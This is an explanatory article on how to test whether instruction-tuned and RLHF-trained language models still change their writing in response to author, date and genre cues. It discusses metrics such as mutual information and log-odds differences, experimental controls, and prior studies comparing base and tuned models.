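# Testing whether tuned language models still respond to author, date and genre cues

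## How context shapes what a language model writes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train it only to make these predictions, using an enormous collection of books, web pages, news and forum threads. After this training, what it writes depends heavily on the text it is given. Given the opening of a legal judgment or a diary entry, it writes more of the same. Most people only use models that a developer has trained further to act as a helpful assistant with a recognisable manner of its own. Researchers can test whether, and by how much, these models still write differently when the context names an author, a date or a genre.

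### Prediction as conditioning

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far, called the context. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats.

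Call a *cue* any statement or sample in the context that says who wrote a text, when, or in what genre. A cue is just more context, so it enters the formula like everything else. With c for the cue and x₁, x₂, x₃ for the tokens that follow it:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The context c appears in every factor, so a header can still affect the five-hundredth word. It has this effect because the training documents came with similar labels. Encyclopedia entries had encyclopedia headings, blog posts had dates, and court judgments had the names of the parties. A network that predicts text well has to learn what tends to follow each.

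Here is an invented example (no model produced it). The opening sentence is "Radium has found many uses since its discovery." Three headers might lead to three continuations:

- *An encyclopedia of 1913:* "Its salts, though costly beyond any other article of commerce, are now employed by physicians against cancer, and with every promise of success."
- *A personal blog, March 2020:* "Most of them were terrible ideas, and if you've never read about the women who painted watch dials with it, buckle up."
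- *A court judgment:* "The respondent's use of it at a works in Essex, between 1951 and 1964, is the subject of this appeal."

Some arithmetic, also invented, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 5% of the training documents with this opening are old reference works, that the phrase "with every promise of success" turns up next in 1 in 50 of those, and that it turns up in 1 in 5,000 of the rest. With no header, the phrase has a probability of 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.0002, or about 1 in 840. A header that raises the share of old reference works to 95% brings the probability to about 1 in 53, sixteen times higher, though the opening sentence is the same. (The network need not carry out this sum anywhere inside itself. The sum describes the distribution that good prediction would approach.)

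A header is only evidence of a text's origin. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a prompt conditions the model on the presence of some text, not on that text being true. In a web-scraped corpus, a page headed "1913" might be a scan of an original, a pastiche or a history teacher's worksheet. So a base model that uses a modern phrase in a "1913" article may be predicting its training data quite accurately.

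Without a cue about author, date or genre, a model still writes from a default author, date and genre of sorts, set by the mix of training text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* gives the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It will name France as champions, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) measures the default date directly, using the probabilities of past, present and future verb forms after "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050. From these it derives the year that the model's verb tenses imply is current. Across 13 models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

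### Labels put there on purpose

Labels appear haphazardly in ordinary training text. Several groups have added them deliberately, and their results show most clearly what a cue can do.

The best-known early system is CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters. Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained it on 140 GB of text (*CTRL*, 2019) and started every training sequence with a *control code*, a token that named the source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. After training, a user could keep the same prompt and change only the code. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under the Horror code, while under Reviews it continued with "is a tool and this one does the job well" and a rating of 4.0. Web addresses also served as codes and could include a date. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister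 and varied the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

These are samples picked for display, and one contains an error. The 2007 address, dated 20 September, has Blair as prime minister, though he had left office that June. The date still moved the text to roughly the right years.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) studied dates more systematically in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They worried that a model trained on ten years of undated news would average over facts that change. It would treat "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" and "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Juventus" as rival answers to one question, and end up with little confidence in either. To prevent this, they put a prefix such as "year: 2018" in front of each training text. They used T5, which fills in blanks rather than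 continuing from the left, but the conditioning works the same way. They compared a model trained on news from 2010 to 2018 without dates, a model trained on the same news with the prefix, and a set of nine models, each trained on a single year.

On questions whose answer changes with time, the undated model scored 28.1, the nine yearly models 28.5 and the dated model 29.6. These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap in words between the answer given and the right one, out of 100. For 2019 and 2020, years after the training news ended, the scores were 19.8, 21.8 and 22.2. The prefix therefore helped by a point or two, without the ninefold increase in parameters that the yearly models required. All the scores were low, however, so a model can take account of a date and still get most of the facts of that year wrong.

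Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give partial evidence of how much a label's effect depends on the model having seen labels in training. They put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They then placed made-up but suggestive addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, in front of test questions. The average score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while that of an ordinary model of the same size rose from 55.7 to 55.8. Those gaps are small, and each model comes from a single training run. When the questions came without worked examples, a larger gap appeared on a test of common sense, where the score was 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of the forum 4chan. Wikipedia's address, however, made the output of both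 models less toxic. Ordinary training evidently leaves some response to labels, and training with explicit labels strengthens it.

*MAPLE* (2026) found a compatible result for geography. Keeping the source labels on news text during training gave a modest, consistent benefit over supplying them only when the model is used. The paper suggests trying labels for publication date and source type next.

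### From base model to assistant

A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token, which makes it an awkward assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. According to *Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching slides from Calvin University, users of such a model have to ask themselves what the document would look like.

Developers therefore continue with *post-training*, which produces a *tuned model*. Post-training usually begins with *instruction tuning*, in which the model trains on examples of requests paired with good responses until it reliably responds to requests. In *preference training*, which comes next, the model produces several answers, people or another model judge which is better, and an update makes answers like the preferred one more probable. This reweights what the base model could already write. The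 best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers also train the model against a written specification of the character they want, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes.

All this training uses a fixed layout called the *chat template*, markup that divides the text into turns and labels each one: *system* for standing directions on how the model should act, *user* for the person's messages, and *assistant* for the model's replies. The template joins these turns into a single string of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that every model of this type continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training. The markup is thus itself a strong cue that the text is a conversation with an AI assistant. It accompanied the post-training conversations as consistently as a control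 code accompanied the horror stories in CTRL.

The *assistant persona* is the character that speaks in the assistant's turns. It is helpful and polite, with a style and views of its own. Post-training isn't strictly necessary to produce it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recall an earlier experiment in which fourteen sample conversations, placed in the context, were enough to make a base model respond as a rudimentary assistant. They argue that a model can still simulate a great range of characters after post-training, which mostly selects and refines the one that appears in the assistant's turns. If so, a cue that clearly indicates another writer should still be able to make the model write as that writer.

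Other evidence, however, suggests that RLHF changes more than the choice of character. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families predicted all sorts of documents worse after RLHF than before it, and that further training on such documents did not close the gap. Those models are old now, and worse next-token prediction doesn't by itself show that a byline or a date has lost its effect. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

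### Two ways to present a cue

A user can prompt a model for a 1913 encyclopedia article on radium in two ways. In *document framing*, the prompt is written as part of an existing document. The user types the encyclopedia's heading, the year, the entry's title and its first sentence, and the model predicts the rest of the article. In *instruction framing*, the user makes a request to the assistant, such as "Write the entry on radium as an encyclopedia of 1913 would have printed it." The model then predicts how an assistant would respond to that request, and the result may be much quainter than real prose from 1913.

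Base models work well when given a document to continue but follow instructions poorly. With tuned models, document framing is hard to separate from instructions. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of existing texts and compared their output with the real remainder. Base models continued the text, but tuned models tended to treat it as a task and would summarise it, rate it or answer a question in it. The researchers had to add a system prompt asking the tuned models for a continuation "in the same manner and style", while the base models received only the document. This was probably unavoidable, but it means that differences between the two groups may be due partly to the added instruction and not only to tuning.

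Document framing can still affect what a tuned model writes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a trial with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that had been through RLHF but still accepted raw text without a chat template. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the model began by writing that there was unfortunately no single solution. When "ARC Technical Report" preceded the same title, naming an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction saying that the full solution would follow, but then gave only a general outline. Each result was a single output from a first attempt.

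### Style, knowledge and stance

That last result, in which the cue changed how confident the text sounded but barely changed its substance, is typical of a wider difficulty. A text framed as someone else's can fit its frame in *style* (vocabulary, sentence length, layout), *knowledge* (which facts appear) and *stance* (the attitudes and assumptions the text expresses), and a cue can change one without changing the others. In the radium example, a model might write flawless Edwardian sentences but mention the dial painters who fell ill in the 1920s. It might keep to the facts known in 1913 but present them in a chatbot's bulleted prose. Or it might get both right but end with a reminder that radioactive materials require professional supervision, which reflects the assistant's stance rather than the encyclopedia's.

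Which of these failures matters depends on how the model is used. Novelists mostly need the style, and Milička and colleagues offer their benchmark partly for people who write fiction with these models. For forecasters, knowledge matters most. An easy way to test whether a model can forecast is to ask it about past events and tell it to answer as if it were still, say, January 2022. If later facts slip in, the score measures memory. Historians who want a model to stand in for readers or writers of a past period need all three, and the stance may be the hardest to check. Instead of relying on cues, some researchers train models from scratch on period text, so that there is no later knowledge to keep out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) is an example of this approach.

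Hubinger and other alignment researchers proposed getting useful work out of very capable models by conditioning alone. The prompt would describe a situation in which careful human researchers have written something valuable, and the model would predict the text. The method depends on the cue, which has to make the model predict real research rather than a parody or an April Fools' post. For safety, the cue also has to make the model predict text written by humans rather than by another AI system. One version of the proposal would put a future date on the document, in the hope of seeing later research early.

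Researchers found that future dates worked poorly as cues at the time. GPT-3.5 tended to write about a future year from the standpoint of the present. When they asked a related model whether dated newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected those dated after 2022, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. They had originally included a demonstration with a future date in the prompt, but removed it after further trials made them doubt that the date had a clear effect.

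## How to measure the effect of a cue

A handful of outputs isn't enough to show whether a cue works. Suppose a tuned model receives the heading of a 1913 encyclopedia and writes about radium in modern prose. The date may have had no effect, or it may have made period prose ten times more likely, from one output in a thousand to one in a hundred, in which case most outputs would still be modern. Telling these cases apart requires exact definitions, many samples and control conditions.

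### Default, sensitivity and fidelity

A model's *default* is what it writes when the context contains no cue. Its *sensitivity* is how much its output changes when only the cue changes, and its *fidelity* is how closely its output under a cue matches real text that fits the cue.

A model can have high fidelity to a cue and low sensitivity to it, or the reverse. A model trained only on old encyclopedias would write a faithful entry under a 1913 heading and much the same entry under a 2020 heading, so its fidelity to 1913 would be high and its sensitivity to the date close to zero. A model that imitated Dickens whenever it saw a date before 1950 would be very sensitive to dates, but its fidelity to 1913 would be low.

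In research on opinions, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) draws a similar distinction between *default collapse*, in which a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one point of view, and *steerability loss*, in which instructions to take another point of view become less effective. Either can occur without the other. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term *in-context steerability* for a model's ability to override its default using information in the context. It contrasts this with the older use of worked examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation, where the examples mainly show which task to do. With an author or date cue, many outputs are acceptable, and the model has to shift its probabilities across all of them.

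### Three ways to put a number on sensitivity

As before, p(x | c) is the probability of text x under cue c. For two cues, a and b, let m(x) be the average of p(x | a) and p(x | b). The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the outputs is

JSD = ½ Σ p(x | a) log₂ [p(x | a) / m(x)] + ½ Σ p(x | b) log₂ [p(x | b) / m(x)]

where the sums run over all possible texts. It is 0 if the cue makes no difference and 1 bit if no text could appear under both cues.

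*Mutual information* extends this to any number of cues. It is the amount that a reader learns about the cue, on average, from seeing the output:

I(C; X) = Σ p(c) Σ p(x | c) log₂ [p(x | c) / p(x)]

Here p(c) is how often the tester uses each cue, and p(x) is the probability of the text averaged over cues. With two cues used equally often, the mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

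Because nobody can sum over all possible texts, testers either reduce each text to something countable, such as "period" or "modern", or train a classifier to guess the cue from the text. If a classifier distinguishes two equally frequent cues with accuracy A (above one half, on texts it did not train on), the mutual information between cue and text is at least 1 + A log₂ A + (1 − A) log₂ (1 − A) bits. An accuracy of 90% means the mutual information is at least 0.53 bits. The true value may be higher, because a better classifier might find differences that the first one missed. A small test set also makes the accuracy estimate imprecise. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), a study of how models simulate groups of people, used 100 outputs for each condition and held back a fifth of them to test the classifier. That leaves 40 texts for each comparison of two conditions, so an accuracy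 near chance has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

The *likelihood gain* requires no generated text. The tester takes a real document, such as an entry printed in 1913, and computes

log p(text | right cue) − log p(text | wrong cue)

by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each heading. A positive value means that the right heading made the real text easier to predict. Dividing by the number of tokens makes long and short texts comparable. Since the text is real, the measure also bears on fidelity, though it has a weakness of its own. Each token is predicted from the genuine words before it, and after a few hundred words of Edwardian prose the heading adds little that the prose hasn't already given away. Most of the gain will tend to come early in the text, so testers should report it by position as well as in total. They also need a model that returns probabilities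 for text they supply, which many commercial services don't allow.

### Why a moved default can look like lost sensitivity

Preference training usually rewards some outputs while penalising the model for moving too far from the base model. The standard penalty is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-ratio between the tuned and base probabilities of the texts that the tuned model writes. Training then aims to maximise the expected reward minus 1/β times this divergence, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

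p_tuned(x | c) ∝ p_base(x | c) × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, the probabilities under each cue are rescaled to add up to one. The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the result in a few lines. Set the derivative of the objective with respect to each text's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The log of the tuned probability then equals the log of the base probability plus the scaled reward plus a constant. (Papers disagree about β. Dierking and colleagues multiply the reward by it, as here, while others divide by it, so "high β" can mean strong training in one paper and weak training in the next.)

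In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The penalty keeps every text that the base model could write possible, though perhaps very unlikely, whereas without it the best solution would be to write only the text with the highest reward.

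Now an invented example. The base model writes period prose with probability 0.9 under a 1913 cue and 0.1 under a 2020 cue, and otherwise writes modern prose. The reward favours modern prose by β × reward = 3, whichever cue is present. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, training multiplies the weight of modern prose by 20.1 under both cues:

- Under the 1913 cue, period prose falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20.1), or about 0.31.
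- Under the 2020 cue, it falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 20.1), or about 0.006.

The measures of sensitivity then disagree. In this table, log-odds and likelihood gains use natural logarithms, and each style counts as a single text.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of period prose, 1913 cue | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Probability of period prose, 2020 cue | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Gap between the two | 0.80 | 0.30 |
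| Mutual information, in bits | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Best possible accuracy at guessing the cue | 90% | 65% |
| Likelihood gain on period prose | 2.20 | 4.03 |
| Likelihood gain on modern prose | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| Difference in log-odds | 4.39 | 4.39 |

Tuning pushed the model towards modern prose equally for both dates, when the push is measured in log-odds. The odds of period prose are p / (1 − p), and in both models the 1913 cue multiplies them by 81 compared with the 2020 cue. The difference in log-odds between the two cues is therefore the natural logarithm of 81, or 4.39, in both models. The tuned model appears to have lost most of its sensitivity to the date if the effect is measured by the gap, the mutual information or the classifier.

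A test should include real texts for both cues, because the two likelihood gains add up to the difference in log-odds. Tuning nearly doubled the gain on real texts from 1913 but almost eliminated the gain on those from 2020, so either set alone would give a misleading measure of how tuning changed the model's sensitivity.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rescaling constant cancels when one compares the probabilities of two texts. For texts x and y under the same cue, the tuned log-ratio is the base log-ratio plus β times the difference in their rewards. Subtracting the same expression for a second cue cancels the reward term too, provided that the reward didn't depend on the cue. If the difference in log-odds between the cues falls, tuning has therefore done more than shift the log-odds equally under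 both. For example, if tuning pushed towards modern prose by 5 under the 1913 cue and 3 under the 2020 cue, the difference would fall from 4.39 to 2.39. The difference can also rise, as it should when raters reward the model for writing 1913 prose on request.

The cancellation is exact for a fixed pair of texts scored under both cues. For broad categories, it holds only if every text in a category earns the same reward, or if the mix of texts within the category is the same under both cues. Suppose the raters also dislike offensive opinions, and period prose contains more of them under the 1913 cue. The log-odds for "period prose" as a whole would then change even though the reward never depended on the heading. Estimates from samples are also unreliable when a style is rare. At a probability of 0.0055, which the table rounds to 0.006, a batch of 100 outputs will more often than not contain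 no period prose, and the log-odds can't be computed from a count of zero. On average, about 1,800 outputs would be needed to get ten examples.

Actual post-training only approximates the formula. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a badly chosen target from a failure to reach it, and either could reduce sensitivity to the cue. According to Hubinger and colleagues, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training early. Instruction tuning doesn't follow the formula at all. So we can't tell from a fall in the log-odds difference alone which part of the training caused it.

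Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of disagreements over cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism, and found that the models became harder to steer to the other side. They counted a question as steerable only if the requested answer was more probable under both instructions. The tuned model in the example above would fail that test because it writes period prose only 31% of the time when the cue is 1913, even though its log-odds difference is intact. Their measure therefore can't distinguish a strong default from lost sensitivity. The difference in log-odds can, and they recorded the answer probabilities needed to calculate it.

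### Designing the test

The two cues in a pair should differ in only one respect. Comparing "encyclopedia, 1913" with "blog, 2020" changes both date and genre. Measuring fidelity also requires real texts for each cue to compare with the model's output. The test should combine every cue with every topic in a fixed list, because otherwise a classifier can guess the date from the subject. The topics should be ones that people wrote about under all the cues, so a 1913 and 2020 pair could use radium but not smartphones. Two cues, twenty topics and 25 samples of each combination give 1,000 texts. The classifier should train on some topics and be tested on the rest.

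Next come the controls, here with invented headings for the radium entry:

- **No cue:** the entry's title and first sentence alone. This gives the default.
- **Wrong cue:** a heading of the same form that names another year, such as 2020. Without it, a test can't tell a response to 1913 from a response to any encyclopedia heading with a date in it. To test fidelity, compare real entries from 1913 with the outputs under both headings. The 1913 outputs should be closer.
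- **Irrelevant cue:** a line of similar length with no information about author, date or genre, such as "Document 4 of 12". Models often change their output when any line is added, and this measures by how much. The line needs some care, because even "Scanned at 300 dpi" would hint at an old printed page.

Cheng and colleagues used another control that carries over well to dates and genres. They asked the model for text from a given kind of person without specifying a topic, which showed what it associated with that kind of person in general. The equivalent here is a 1913 heading with no entry title.

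Texts should be the same length when their style is compared, because many style measures depend on length. A long text repeats more words than a short one, so its vocabulary looks poorer. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compares six recent models as imitators of Amazon reviewers. It cuts every generated review at a sentence boundary to about 700 words, the length of the human reviews. Sometimes length is a real effect of the cue, as when a telegram is shorter than an encyclopedia entry. In that case, a study should report the lengths first, then compare passages of equal size.

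#### How to deliver the cue

A *document header* is the fairest way to compare a tuned model with its base model, since both can receive exactly the same characters. But a tuned model may still treat the document as a task, and the chat markup is a competing cue. Testers who can run the model themselves can omit the markup, and should try the header with and without it.

A *system prompt* ("You are writing for an encyclopedia published in 1913") is closer to how people use tuned models. But it leaves the same uncertainty as the comparison by Milička and colleagues, in which only the tuned models received an instruction.

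*Writing samples* are the only practical choice for an author the model doesn't know. A famous name tests both whether the model knows the author's style and whether it will write in it. Samples supply the style, but the model may also reuse their topics and sentences. The new text should therefore be on a topic that the samples don't cover, as in Gupta and Ishihara's design.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. Gupta and Ishihara compared a minimal prompt with one that gave detailed stylistic guidance. For five of the six models, the average distance from the author's samples changed by less than 0.016, on a scale where reviews by different people are 0.37 apart. The sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast, did worse by 0.085 with the detailed prompt. Sorensen and colleagues gave each tuned model three prompt formats, including the one that the base model received, and kept the best result.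 This gives the tuned model a small advantage, so the evidence is more convincing if it still does worse. They found that tuned models still usually gave real answers a lower likelihood than their base models did.

#### Memorised and copied text

If a model has memorised the 1913 entry, the heading may help it recall the text, in which case the likelihood gain will mostly measure memory. Using little-known texts, or archives digitised after the model's training data ended, reduces the problem. Searching generated text for long runs of words shared with the original or with any samples in the prompt can reveal copying. Milička and colleagues inspected their models' continuations and found none that reproduced the original text exactly.

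Copying from samples can change a result completely. In Gupta and Ishihara's comparison, Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the reviewers' styles by a wide margin, but copying evidently accounted for a good deal of that lead. Gemini copied about 700 sentences word for word from the samples under each type of prompt. To check how often people repeat themselves, the researchers compared each reviewer's own texts with one another and found 58 exact matches across all 100 reviewers.

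#### The noise floor

Two real encyclopedia entries from 1913 differ in style, so a model should not have to match either one exactly. The *noise floor* is the difference between two real texts, or two halves of one text, that share an author, date and genre. Milička and colleagues, for example, used differences between halves of the same human text.

Gupta and Ishihara measured the floor for authors with a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, trained so that texts by the same person get similar lists. On average, two reviews by one person were 0.197 apart, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. Gemini's imitations averaged 0.300 from their samples, well above the same-author figure. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers had picked the 100 most consistent reviewers as targets, and those people's selected reviews were only 0.131 apart. A floor should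 come from the same kind of texts that the model is asked to imitate.

Sensitivity needs its own baseline because two batches of output under the *same* cue will differ by chance, and small-sample estimates of the Jensen-Shannon divergence tend to be above zero even when the cue has no effect. A simple way to get this baseline is to shuffle the cue labels among the outputs for each topic many times, recompute the measure after each shuffle, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

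#### Sampling and comparison with the base model

The formulas describe a distribution, so each prompt needs repeated samples at *temperature* 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and at 0 the model always gives the same output. In the radium example, if each style were a single text, the style with probability 0.31 would never appear at temperature 0. The tuned model would write modern prose under both cues and appear completely insensitive to them. Milička and colleagues tested temperatures 0 and 1, while Gupta and Ishihara used 0.7 throughout, so their results are harder to relate to the underlying probabilities. The test also needs many topics, even if each has many samples, and error bars should come from resampling whole topics.

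A test needs a rule, set in advance, for handling refusals and chat phrases ("Sure, here's the entry"). Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, removed chat phrases from rewritten texts and filtered out refusals, which made up at most 6 of about 2,000 outputs in their main results. Where refusals are common, dropping them makes a model look more faithful to the cue than it is. It is better to report the results both with and without refusals.

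The last step is to run the same test on the base model and subtract its sensitivity from the tuned model's, topic by topic, then do the same for fidelity. This is necessary because a tuned model with low sensitivity to dates may have inherited that from a base model that never learned much about them. The subtraction should cover the difference in log-odds as well as the mutual information, for the reasons in the worked example. If a developer hasn't released the base model, a test can still measure the tuned model's sensitivity, but not how tuning changed it.

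A *recognition* question can help explain a loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues described one side of a dispute and asked the model which of two answers expressed it, presenting the answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second option. The wording was nearly the same as when they asked the model to choose an answer itself. In their experiments, recognition and steerability mostly fell together. Brief further training on recognition questions raised both from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions, while the trained default mostly remained. Because the two kinds of prompt were so similar, some of the recovery may have come from practice with the format.

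### Sensitivity without fidelity is caricature

A model can score very well on sensitivity by overdoing the cue. Suppose that real encyclopedia entries use "upon" twice in every 1,000 words in 1913 and 0.5 times in 2020, and that the model uses it six times under the 1913 cue and 0.5 times under the 2020 cue. A classifier would have an easy job telling the model's outputs apart, much easier than with the real entries. But the change in the model's prose is almost four times the real one. (These figures are invented.)

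Cheng and colleagues define caricature as *individuation* plus *exaggeration*. A simulated person is individuated if a classifier can tell the text from what the model writes for an unspecified "person" on the same topic. It is exaggerated if the text is more about the persona than about the topic. They measure exaggeration by placing each output on a scale from 0, where it resembles the answer with no persona, to 1, where it resembles what the model writes about the persona with no topic. In one of their examples, GPT-4 concentrated on identity when it wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, but kept to the subject when it wrote as an unspecified person. Simulations of political and marginalised groups were especially prone to this, as were simulations on general, uncontroversial topics. GPT-4 is an old model, but the method applies to any. It compares a model's outputs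 only with other outputs of the same model, so it can detect exaggeration but can't show how real people write.

Chang and colleagues measure distance from a target in tests where a model rewrites a text, for example to make it more formal. They place the original, the target and the output in a space of text features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and split the error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction. *Side effects* are movements at right angles to that direction.

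The same split works for a cue, with the default as the starting point and real text as the target. Take two features, old-fashioned vocabulary and sentence length. If the default is at (0.2, 0.3) and real 1913 entries are at (0.6, 0.3), the ideal change is 0.4 in vocabulary and none in length. A model whose output is at (0.8, 0.6) has overshot in vocabulary by 0.2, half the distance it should have moved. It has also moved 0.3 in sentence length, where no change was needed, and this is about 45% of its total movement of 0.67. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the comparable median for side effects was 72% for the best Llama 3 model. They tested explicit instructions, not dates or authors, but their result is a reason not to judge a cue by a single feature.

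Averages can also hide a lack of variety. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) cites earlier work by O'Sullivan in which models' creative writing formed tight clusters, while human writing was more varied. A model might match the average sentence length and vocabulary of 1913 but write every entry in the same voice. A test of fidelity should therefore also compare the variation among the model's texts with the variation among real ones.

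### What judges can miss

Simple counts, such as word frequencies and sentence lengths, are easy to check. Chang and colleagues chose rule-based measures for this reason, since an error in a learned judge could be mistaken for an error in the model under test. But counts measure only the features a researcher has chosen, so a text can match Edwardian sentence lengths even if it contains nothing an Edwardian would have written.

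Trained classifiers pick up patterns that nobody listed, including unwanted ones such as a leftover chat phrase, a difference in length, or a sentence copied from the samples. High accuracy shows that outputs under two cues differ, but not that they differ in the way real texts do. To check this, researchers can train the classifier only on real texts and then apply it to the model's outputs. Some tests of period style do this with judges trained on dated documents. Even then, the classifier may respond to a few exaggerated markers, in which case a caricature would score higher than an authentic text.

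Human readers can notice an anachronism or a false tone that no feature captures. They are less reliable at judging whether a text is authentic. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of. Most readers have little experience of encyclopedias from 1913, so a caricature of one may well convince them. Gupta and Ishihara also cite studies in which readers failed to detect a model's imitation of an individual author.

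Being told who wrote a text also affects how readers judge it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which version better matched the named style. Readers chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without author labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The two labelled conditions used the same texts but differed by 13.7 percentage points.

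Thirteen language models did the same task, and the labels affected them far more. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones, a difference of 34.3 points between correct and swapped labels. Neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") gave much the same result, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the effect. Language-model judges are also known to prefer longer answers, answers in a certain position and text from their own family of models. A tuned judge may also share the weakness being tested. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, tuning made models worse at recognising which text fits a cue, so a judge with similar training could accept modern prose as a fair imitation of prose from 1913.

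Judges of either kind should therefore work blind, with the labels and chat phrases removed and the texts in random order. Before they see any model output, they should sort real texts whose author, date and genre the tester already knows. If a judge can't distinguish a real 1913 entry from a real 2020 one, that judge's assessments of imitations aren't useful.

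## Comparing a tuned model with the base model it came from

To find out whether post-training caused a tuned model's weak response to a cue, a tester can score the tuned model and its base model on the same real texts. The usual score is the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the text, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The two models normally divide text into the same tokens, so their losses on a given text are comparable.

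Sorensen and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale and concluded that tuning makes models worse at adapting to new information in the context. Their counts are less decisive than they look, because part of the effect comes from overconfidence, which raises the loss even when a model uses its context well.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

When a prompt elicits a skill, a model can put nearly all its probability on one answer, but in-context steerability requires it to treat many sources of text as possible, then shift its probabilities by the right amount in response to examples. Sorensen and colleagues give an example similar to an author cue, in which a user wants an email in their own style and supplies either samples of their writing or a detailed description of it.

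Their test set, Spectrum Suite, has over 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources. The tasks include one person's answers to the World Values Survey, one viewer's film ratings, haiku, and random draws from a normal distribution. Each task is a series of examples, usually preceded by a short description. Each example has an output, such as a survey answer, and many also have an input, such as the survey question.

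The score for an example depends on everything that comes before it. With z for the description and y₀, y₁, … for the outputs in order, the loss after k earlier examples is

loss(k) = −log p(yₖ | z, y₀, …, yₖ₋₁)

where the context also includes any inputs. In the World Values Survey task, for instance, the model predicts a respondent's next answer from up to 21 earlier ones. The researchers averaged the loss over k, starting at one earlier example and stopping at a limit set for each task so that the whole series fitted into 1,024 tokens. For tasks with a small set of possible answers, they also recorded how often the model's likeliest answer was the right one.

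They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the base models with plain labels ("Description", "Input", "Output") and tried three formats with each tuned model. Gemma and Qwen did best with a long chat prompt that described the task as imitating a process that might be random. Llama did best with the plain labels, so its base and tuned versions received the same prompt. Llama's chat format would also be a problem in a test of dates, because it puts a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a current date at the top of the context, which would conflict with a 1913 heading.

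### What changed after tuning

This table gives the number of comparisons in which tuning made a significant difference. Each comparison is one task for one pair of models.

| Measure | Tuned worse | No clear difference | Tuned better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Spectrum Suite | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss, fixed answers, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, fixed answers, Llama | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss, free text, all three | 117 | 25 | 2 |
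| Accuracy, capability tasks | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Some of these rows don't match the totals Sorensen and colleagues give. They report 76 accuracy comparisons, but the three counts add up to 75. The lower figure is probably right, since three pairs tested on the same tasks should give a multiple of three, and the loss counts imply 25 tasks for each pair. The capability counts add up to 23, but eight datasets for each of three pairs should give 24. The paper shows individual results only in charts, so neither discrepancy can be resolved from its tables. A difference of one comparison wouldn't change the overall result.

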